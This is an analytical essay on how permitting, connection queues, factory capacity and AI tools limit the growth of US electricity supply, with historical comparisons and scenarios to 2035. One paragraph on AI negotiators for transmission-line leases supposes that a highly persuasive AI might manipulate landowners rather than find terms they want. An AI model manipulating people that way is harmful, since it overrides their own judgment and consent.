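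Some of the new objections will be valid. A town that can't afford an air-quality consultant could use AI to check a developer's pollution model, and a conservation group with one lawyer could use it to prepare a case within the 150 days that Congress now allows. Developers have always been able to pay for such expertise. A valid objection may delay a project but save time later if it leads the developer to correct a mistake before construction. A developer could use AI to find the mistake before applying, which would be better for everyone.

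Whether objections come in faster than agencies can review them depends on whether AI helps objectors or agencies more. An agency can group 5,000 near-identical comments and answer them once, so volume alone should matter less than it used to. Five hundred distinct, technically sound comments would be much harder to handle because specialists would need to investigate each one.

### Errors and signatures

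Small error rates add up over a long document. If an environmental impact statement has 100 sections, and each has a 1 percent chance of containing a serious mistake that reviewers miss, the chance of at least one such mistake is 63 percent. With an error rate of 0.1 percent, it would be about 10 percent. Human authors make mistakes too, so AI only needs to do better than them. Acharya and colleagues found recurring problems with citations and specific facts, which an opponent's lawyer can easily check.

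Mistakes in a NEPA review now harm developers less than they did a few years ago, because the Supreme Court and Congress have both limited what judges can do about a poor review. Agencies can therefore take more risk with AI drafts. But courts can still stop a project for breaking other laws, and a mistake about a river does the same environmental damage whether or not it delays the project.

Mistakes in grid studies mostly lead to wrong bills or overloaded lines. Automation may well improve on human work in these studies. SPP's staff, for example, left 4.5 GW of projects out of the model for the Clear Creek wind farm. MISO and the makers of SUGAR have written automatic checks for common data errors and for inconsistencies between MISO's records.

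A federal official also has to sign the decision at the end of an environmental review, and the agency remains responsible for the review even when a developer's consultants wrote it. Checking the citations is a greater burden than reading the text. A hundred sections of the average length in the PNNL test would total about 127,000 words, which a person can read in 11 hours, but they would also cite about 600 documents. The official has to rely on staff or on more AI to confirm that the citations are right.

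If agencies let one AI system check another's work and have officials sign off on the result, approval will take minutes. Judges and the public might accept this if the checks had a good record. After one bad accident, they might demand that people do the checking again. Agencies could build a record for the AI checks by having specialists audit a random sample of the reviews, which would take much less time than checking them all.

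### What far more capable AI could change

The tools described so far do existing tasks faster. People who expect AI to remove most of the delays are often thinking of more ambitious systems that could redesign the rules, negotiate with everyone affected and run the factories.

Better rules could save years, as SPP's new process shows, and AI could test thousands of designs against simulated developers who try to exploit them. Adoption can be quick. FERC accepted SPP's plan a little over four months after SPP filed it in November 2025, though that plan was popular with the companies it affected. A capable enough AI system might have found a version of PJM's rejected data center plan that FERC would accept, but only Congress can change how federal law divides authority between FERC and the states.

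AI might be even more useful in negotiation. Suppose a transmission line needs leases from 100 landowners. If each has a 95 percent chance of agreeing, the chance that all of them agree is about 0.6 percent. At 99 percent each it is 37 percent, and at 99.9 percent it is 90 percent. Small improvements in each negotiation would therefore make it much more likely that every landowner agrees. An AI negotiator could talk to every household privately, find out whether it cared most about money, noise or the view, and adjust the route and the offer accordingly, more thoroughly than any developer could afford to have people do.

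Several things would limit what an AI negotiator could achieve. Owners who know that the line can't go around them have a reason to hold out for more, however good the negotiator is. A promise to keep a plant quiet for 30 years is useful only if the company can be relied on to keep it. Some people also object to a project for reasons that money can't settle, as the tribes who opposed the SunZia line did. If a negotiator were persuasive enough to win over nearly everyone, people would worry that it was manipulating them instead of finding terms they wanted, and governments might restrict its use.

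Even with excellent AI, a developer would need the landowner's signature or a court order to take the land, the state's approval of the route, and in many places a vote by the county. Legislatures could change nearly all of these requirements, and the 2026 permitting law suggests that they can move fast when enough people want the same thing. It is unclear whether voters who have just restricted data centers in dozens of places would want such changes.

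Factories need less public consent, so AI could in principle change them sooner. A transformer factory whose engineers design every order from scratch could use AI to prepare designs and answer customers' questions. Suppose an order takes 128 weeks, the average for a power transformer in 2025, and 16 of those weeks go to design and approval. Cutting those 16 weeks by 90 percent would reduce the total to about 114 weeks. The gain would be much larger if a shortage of design engineers limited the factory's output, because the whole backlog would move faster. If the factory instead lacked workers to wind copper, finishing designs sooner would not speed up deliveries.

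AI that predicts which castings will fail might help turbine foundries scrap fewer blades. If better process control cut a foundry's scrap from 20 blades in every 100 to 10, the same furnaces would yield 90 good blades instead of 80, an increase of 12.5 percent. That is about the increase GE Vernova needs each year to reach its 2030 target. But the foundry would get this gain only once, and power companies would still want proof that blades made in a new way would last.

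There is little public evidence of such gains so far. GE Vernova is raising its turbine output largely by installing new machines. Even Hitachi, which sells AI for grid studies, is building and enlarging plants to make more transformers.

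## From waiting times to growth rates

Even with a five-year wait, the power supply can grow quickly if developers apply early enough. But a longer wait means more projects must be under way at once, and at high growth rates their number becomes very large.

Suppose total capacity K grows at a steady rate g and every project takes L years. In L years, capacity will be Ke^(gL), where e is about 2.718. Every plant that opens before then must already be under way, so:

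projects under way = K(e^(gL) − 1)

The rate g is continuously compounded, so g is about 0.068 for growth of 7 percent a year and 0.693 for yearly doubling. The table gives the projects under way as a multiple of present capacity.

| Yearly growth | One-year wait | Five-year wait | Ten-year wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 7 percent | 0.07 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 19 percent (doubling in four years) | 0.2 | 1.4 | 4.7 |
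| 100 percent (doubling every year) | 1 | 31 | 1,023 |

The United States has about 1,300 GW of generating capacity, according to *The Electric Grid*, an online explainer. With a five-year wait, growing 7 percent a year would require about 520 GW of projects under way. In *An Inflection Point for the U.S. Power Sector*, Taylor and Reolfi (2026) count 333 GW of planned plants at the start of 2025, of which developers canceled 15 GW during the year. Building all 333 GW in five years would increase capacity by 4.7 percent a year, before subtracting closures.

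The connection queue is about six times as large, but developers have built only 13 percent of the capacity they requested. At that completion rate, 7 percent growth would need a queue of 4,000 GW, twice the present one. Doubling every year would need 40,000 GW of projects that actually get built, almost ten times China's entire capacity. Even if every project took one year, doubling would need 1,300 GW, as much as the whole American fleet.

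### When a delay slows growth

Suppose demand has been growing by 2 percent a year and unexpectedly speeds up to 7 percent. If new plants take five years, supply keeps growing at 2 percent for those five years and ends up 21 percent short of demand. After that, supply can also grow at 7 percent, about three and a half years behind demand, so the delay postpones the faster growth but doesn't lower its rate.

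Supply can speed up like this only if grid operators, agencies and factories can handle more projects each year. With steady growth, the capacity that developers start this year must be e^(gL) times the capacity they finish, where g is the continuous annual growth rate and L is the wait in years. With a five-year wait, that ratio is 1.4 for 7 percent growth and 32 for yearly doubling.

Developers also have to finance plants that don't yet earn anything. If they paid the full cost at the start, doubling every year with a five-year wait would mean spending 32 times the cost of the plants opening that year. With a one-year wait, they would spend only twice that cost.

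Knowing how much to build may be the hardest part. The EIA forecasts that American electricity use will grow by less than 2 percent a year through 2027. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Last Great Electrical Buildout and Our Future* (2026), which argues for faster building, cites a forecast of 5.7 percent a year over five years. If utilities built for 5.7 percent annual growth and demand grew by only 2 percent, they would have almost 20 percent too much capacity after five years. If plants took only one year to build, utilities could correct the mistake after overbuilding by less than 4 percent.

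AI makes this problem much worse. The size of the largest data center has doubled every ten months, and at that rate it would grow 64-fold in five years. A company that trusted the trend would have to request about 66 GW today for a single site in 2031. No sensible utility would build for that request, and the company might not want the power by then.

Some economists represent these limits as rising costs instead of a fixed wait. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation affects the economy, assumes that the cost of expanding computing capacity rises more than quadratically with the rate of investment, so doubling the rate more than quadruples the cost. In such a model, spending more always speeds up expansion at least a little. That is a reasonable assumption for turbine factories but a poor one for a county that has banned data centers.

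Builders can also switch technologies. *Grid Capacity Expansion under Data Centers and Electrified Manufacturing Large Loads* (2026) modeled grid investment and found that longer construction times for gas plants shifted investment toward solar and wind. In the model, these delays also led to a large expansion of transmission, which in practice is often the slowest part to build.

American batteries are the best current example of fast growth despite long waits. Capacity grew by an average of 70 percent a year for three years and reached 43.6 GW at the end of 2025, according to the EIA's *Battery storage capacity averaged 70% growth over the last three years* (2026). Developers went through the same connection queues as everyone else, but many had applied years earlier, and factories could supply the equipment. Batteries also started from a small base, which makes fast growth easier. Operators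 have so far reported plans to add only 26 GW in 2027 and 14 GW in 2028.

### The American boom after 1950

American generating capacity grew by 9.5 percent a year in the 1950s, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. President Truman had warned in 1951 of increasing shortages, but by the end of the decade Americans used far more electricity at lower real prices. In the 1960s, demand rose by 8 percent a year and the length of high-voltage lines tripled to 60,000 miles, according to Tilson's *Why the Grid Is Lagging Behind Demand*.

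Past growth was smaller in terawatt-hours than the percentages suggest. Ritchie calculates in *How unprecedented is power demand growth in the United States?* that US generation grew by about 40 terawatt-hours a year in the 1950s and 1960s, and by close to 100 a year in the following three decades. In 2025, generation rose by 2.8 percent to about 4,430 terawatt-hours (Electrical Contractor's *Steady as She Goes* (2026)), an increase of roughly 120. Growth of 3.5 percent a year through the 2030s would add 150 to 250 terawatt-hours every year, which the country has never sustained.

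Congress didn't have to suspend any laws for this boom, most of which came before NEPA. In much of the country, one utility planned both the power plants and the lines. State regulators let it charge customers for the cost of both plus a return, so it had no reason to argue with a separate plant owner over a network upgrade.

Customers also took most of the risk. State regulators had approved large plants at customers' expense, and by the 1970s rising rates had turned many people against the utilities. The coal plants of the period had few pollution controls, which exposed people living nearby to pollution. In 1965, a single faulty relay in Ontario set off a blackout that affected 30 million people.

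Tilson traces the present shortage of interstate lines to two laws from 1935, which divided authority between states and the federal government and confined utilities to limited territories. Those laws probably make interstate lines harder to build, but utilities tripled their high-voltage lines in the 1960s while both were in force. Line growth slowed to about 1.5 percent a year after 1970, well before Congress opened the wholesale market to competition in 1992. Weaker growth in demand probably explains much of the slowdown.

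The boom is the best evidence that a democracy can build quickly in peacetime. Its politics would be harder to copy than its institutions, because the new power plants ran refrigerators and air conditioners that millions of households wanted, while many of today's voters see data centers as benefiting someone else. Manufacturers also had two decades of steady growth to justify new factories, whereas today's manufacturers can't be sure that growth will last a decade.

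### Building for a world war

American electricity generation grew about 12 percent a year from 1939 to 1944, rising by slightly more than 100 terawatt-hours to 231, according to the War Production Board's report *War Production in 1944*. Part of the increase came from running existing plants harder. Operators lost the summer lull in which they usually did repairs. The board, which directed wartime industry, authorized more capacity for 1945 and 1946, mainly so that operators could catch up on maintenance.

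The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power company, grew even faster. Its generating capacity rose from 958 MW in 1940 to more than 2,200 MW in 1945, about 18 percent a year, after it built seven dams and a steam plant under emergency authorizations (TVA's *Service and Sacrifice*). Its engineering and construction workforce peaked at 28,000 people in 1942 (TVA's *The 1940s*).

TVA's quickest large project was Douglas Dam in Tennessee, which it finished in 12 months and 17 days. It had proposed the dam in 1936 but put it off because it would flood some of the area's best farmland. A Tennessee senator opposed the dam, and the dispute lasted until the attack on Pearl Harbor. President Roosevelt signed the bill on January 30, 1942, and the farmers had to leave their land within a few months.

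According to TVA's *What Democracy Can Do*, construction went so fast partly because TVA had just finished a similar dam nearby. Its engineers could reuse the drawings, heavy equipment and experienced crews. They also installed a 30 MW generator already ordered for the other dam, which allowed the new dam to start producing power a year earlier than it otherwise could have. The war removed the political obstacle, but a company building a series of similar plants could get the other advantages in peacetime.

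The defense program was already large in 1941, but its urgency did not get all the planned generating capacity built on time. According to *The Electric Utilities and the War* (Schell, 1942), an article by an engineer at a California utility, utilities had planned to add 3,112 MW that year but fell 600 MW, or 19 percent, short because of scarce materials, labor troubles and turbine makers' other orders. American developers did about as badly in 2025, delivering 53 GW of the 64 GW they were still planning that summer. The country managed in 1941 mainly because the utilities still had more than 9,000 MW of reserve capacity.

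Emergency powers also created a new approval process. Before a utility could connect a large factory, it had to send the War Production Board a special application for a connection designed to use as little scarce metal as possible. Schell describes a tremendous increase in paperwork. In one case, the board suggested replacing the copper conductors in a substation with iron pipe. The utility calculated that it would need 21 four-inch pipes, found some salvaged copper tubing, and got permission to use that instead.

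Ordinary customers waited so that war plants could go first. Small transformers and electricity meters were still in short supply in 1944, and the board rationed new connections. *Industrial Mobilization*, a history of the period, dates the first planning agency to August 1939 and the last major one to May 1943, so these institutions took nearly four years to build. An AI-run administration might set up such a system faster and handle applications better, but it would still have to decide which customers didn't get a transformer.

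### Germany's gas terminals

Germany lost about 50 billion cubic meters of yearly gas supply after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and it had no terminal for importing liquefied natural gas (LNG) by ship. Its parliament passed the LNG Acceleration Act in ten days, and the law took effect on June 1 (Bird & Bird's *German LNG-Terminals*).

The law allowed officials to skip environmental impact assessments and shortened the time for public inspection and objections, according to Bird & Bird's *Hydrogen infrastructure on a detour*. It also simplified the rules for awarding contracts, but it applied only to the facilities it named (Taylor Wessing, 2022). Members of parliament could therefore see which towns would lose the usual protections.

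Builders finished the pier, pipelines and power lines for the floating LNG terminal at Wilhelmshaven, on Germany's North Sea coast, in 194 days (Energy Connects' *Germany launches first new floating LNG terminal in record time*). The terminal opened on December 17, 2022. An early estimate put the cost at $69 million (ENR's *Germany Rushes to Build $69M Gas Import Terminal, Its First*). The same amount would buy less than 50 MW of on-site generators for a data center.

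The job was small as well as urgent. Only 30 to 40 engineers worked on the site each day, according to The National's *Germany ready for winter with speedy new gas terminal tapping global market* (2022). The most complicated equipment, which turns the liquid back into gas, was on a ship the government had chartered. If Germany had needed to order that ship from a yard, waiving the environmental assessment would have saved very little time.

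A second terminal at Wilhelmshaven, under the same emergency law, didn't open until May 2025 (PortNews (2025)). Its ship dated from 2005, so the delay wasn't due to waiting for a new vessel. The law made it possible to finish a terminal in 194 days, but projects could still take longer.

The main drawback was that residents and officials lost the usual chance to learn about environmental damage before construction. An environmental group challenged the permit for another terminal, at Lubmin, but the country's highest administrative court rejected all its objections in November 2024, according to Chambers' *Hengeler Mueller successfully represents Deutsche ReGas before the Federal Administrative Court*. The ruling established that the permit was legal, but not what an environmental assessment would have found.

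Chancellor Olaf Scholz wanted the terminal to set the pace for other German infrastructure (Clean Energy Wire's *Speedy LNG terminal opening should set pace for infrastructure modernisation*). This would be difficult without an equally obvious emergency. Voters could see that Russian gas had stopped and that winter was coming. A shortage of computing mostly hurts the companies that sell it, at least at first. Exempting only a short list of named projects might still work in peacetime, since voters would give up less than under a general exemption.

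### China without an emergency law

China added 543 GW of capacity in 2025, about ten times as much as the United States. The additions included 315 GW of solar, 119 GW of wind and around 93 GW of coal and gas (Free Malaysia Today, *China added record wind and solar power in 2025*, 2026). Total capacity rose by 16.1 percent to 3,890 GW (pv magazine, *China adds 315 GW of solar in 2025*, 2026). The reported growth rates imply that China added roughly 410 GW of solar, wind, coal and gas in 2024.

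China's generating capacity grew more slowly in 2026. It reached 4,160 GW at the end of October, according to Xinhua's *截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量达41.6亿千瓦* (2026), so it rose by about 270 GW in ten months. China added 398 GW in the same months of 2025, according to CEEP-BIT, a Beijing energy research center.

A shortage of factories or permits is unlikely to explain this, since China had built much more the year before. Yicai's *国家能源局：截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量41.6亿千瓦 同比增长10.9%* (2026) reports that the average plant ran for 2,406 hours in those ten months, 214 fewer than a year earlier. Output from the larger producers rose by only 1.8 percent. China seems to have begun to run short of uses for new plants, or of ways to deliver their power.

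Shorter waits make such growth much easier to manage. A country whose capacity grew 16.1 percent a year would need 1.1 times its present capacity under way if projects took five years, but only 0.35 times if they took two. China also opened four ultra-high-voltage transmission lines in 2025, bringing its total to 46, and can now move 370 GW between provinces (S&P Global).

China needed no emergency law, because its ordinary institutions already favor construction. The state owns the main grid companies, and landowners, towns and courts have much less power to stop a project than in the United States. China also makes most of its own panels, batteries and transformers, so its institutions are only part of the explanation. Americans could buy much of that equipment if their government lowered its tariffs, but adopting China's system of consent would mean giving up rights that many of them have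 just used to vote against data centers.

The drawbacks include plants that stand idle for more of the year and a large new coal and gas fleet. People who lose land or clean air to a project also have less chance of being heard than they would in Germany or Tennessee.

### Three scenarios for the United States to 2035

The scenarios below are illustrations, not forecasts, and they share several assumptions:

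- Capacity was 1,300 GW at the end of 2025. The totals include batteries but not plants that never connect to the grid.
- Developers add 60 GW in 2026, and owners retire 10 GW every year.
- A third of the new capacity, and 80 percent of the retired capacity, is dependable at peak demand.
- Buyers want all the power that developers can supply.
- People still do most of the work in factories and on construction sites.

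The figure for 2026 is lower than the 86 GW that developers were planning in February, as reported in the EIA's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026). That plan included 43.4 GW of solar, but developers finished only 11.5 GW in the first half of the year, according to Goodlede's *Utility-Scale Solar Led US Power Plant Additions in First Half of 2026* (2026). The assumption about dependable capacity is based on the planned mix, which is about half solar and more than a quarter batteries. It counts solar at 20 percent of rated capacity, wind at 15, batteries at 50 and gas at 80. If developers built more gas plants, a larger share of the new capacity would be dependable.

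| | Present rules | Reformed rules | Emergency powers with AI-run administration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the law | None after December 2026 | In force by the start of 2028 | In force by the start of 2028 |
| Wait for a new plant | 5 years | Falls to 3 years by 2030 | Falls to 2 years by 2030 |
| Growth in yearly additions | 3 percent | 3 percent, then 10 percent from 2028 | 3 percent, then 25 percent from 2029 |
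| Added in 2026–2030 | 320 GW | 350 GW | 360 GW |
| Added in 2026–2035 | 690 GW | 900 GW | 1,380 GW |
| Added in 2035 alone | 80 GW | 130 GW | 300 GW |
| Average growth in total capacity | 3.8 percent a year | 4.9 percent a year | 7.1 percent a year |
| Net gain in dependable capacity by 2035 | 150 GW | 220 GW | 380 GW |

In the present-rules scenario, the 2026 permitting law and current queue reforms remain in force, but Congress and the states do nothing more. Growth of 3 percent a year assumes that strong demand slightly outweighs the loss of solar and wind tax credits.

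In the second scenario, other grid operators adopt connect and manage or fixed connection fees, states write standard permits, and FERC uses its new siting power when states don't decide. Additions then grow by 10 percent a year, about as fast as GE Vernova plans to expand its turbine output.

The third scenario requires much more. Congress lets a federal agency override states and counties for a list of named projects, and the agency uses AI to run connection studies and prepare permits, with specialists auditing a sample. The government tells manufacturers which orders to fill first and promises to pay for turbines and transformers if private buyers withdraw. Additions grow by 25 percent a year for seven years. That rate is optimistic, since China's wind and solar additions grew by 22 percent in 2025, a record year (China's State Council, 2026).

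American presidents already have some of these powers. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets them put defense-related orders ahead of others, and the Federal Power Act lets the energy secretary order plants to run and utilities to make temporary connections in an emergency. President Trump declared a national energy emergency in January 2025. But neither law provides a general way to override county zoning or a state's refusal of a transmission line, so the third scenario would need a new law, and courts might strike down parts of that law.

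The three scenarios hardly differ before 2030, because most of the plants that will open by then are already under way. Under present rules, dependable capacity would grow by about 66 GW, net of retirements, by the end of 2030. AI data centers would need 45 GW of that to grow from 5 GW to the projected 50 GW, which would leave little for other new demand. Flexible data centers and on-site plants could ease the shortage sooner than a new law could.

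The differences are large by 2035. Still, 380 GW of additional dependable capacity for the whole country would be less than the 500 GW that AI data centers alone would need if demand kept growing tenfold every five years. Total capacity in the emergency scenario would also grow more slowly in percentage terms than it did in the 1950s, although far more capacity would be added each year.

The shorter wait makes the third scenario easier to manage. At the end of 2030, developers would need about 280 GW under way to meet the next two years' additions. If plants still took five years, they would need 1,020 GW under way, all of which would need financing. The growth rate matters even more. If annual additions grew by 15 percent a year instead of 25, the ten-year total would be about 1,000 GW, not much above the reformed scenario, so the country would have given up local control for very little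 extra power.

The emergency scenario yields 690 GW more than present rules. At $1,500 per kilowatt, that extra capacity would cost about $1 trillion, excluding transmission lines. If demand fell, taxpayers would owe manufacturers for equipment that nobody wanted. Rural utilities might also wait longer for transformers, as they did in the war.

AI could overturn the assumption about human labor more easily than the others. If full automation came by 2031 and energy production then doubled in about four years, as *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 2* estimates, the third scenario would be much too low, provided that the wait had also fallen. Doubling in four years would require 1.4 times the country's capacity to be under way if the wait were five years, but only a fifth if it were one year.

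### Building somewhere else

Companies can build in the places where capacity grows fastest, so national growth can rise without any place changing its rules. Suppose a tenth of American capacity is in places where it grows by 20 percent a year, and the rest is in places where it grows by 2 percent. National growth starts at 3.8 percent. After ten years, the fast places have more than a third of the capacity, and national growth is over 8 percent.

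This movement has already begun. Texas accounts for 40 percent of the solar capacity and 53 percent of the battery capacity that developers planned to add in 2026, according to the EIA. Taylor and Reolfi find that Texas, Louisiana and Pennsylvania have about half of all planned fossil-fuel capacity.

Data centers can also move abroad, since users can reach them over fiber-optic cables. Binder argues that a state which bans robots would see its neighbor get rich, and this applies to countries too. In his interview with Forethought, he adds that industrial output matters for military power. The argument is strongest for factories and AI training, and weaker for services that must keep data within a country. American export controls also limit which countries can buy the best chips.

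Places that approve projects quickly can have other risks. Gulf states can offer cheap energy and quick decisions, but Epoch AI warned in April 2026 that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow data center expansion and disrupt Gulf investment in AI. If a company moved there to get a permit two years sooner, a war might delay its project by just as long.

Moving a project to a faster place, like bidding more, often only changes who gets a scarce turbine first. It adds to total supply only where it lets builders use equipment that would have stood idle, or local manufacturers and workers they couldn't have used in the slower place.

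Nor do fast places always stay fast, as the 2026 pause on data center development in Texas showed.
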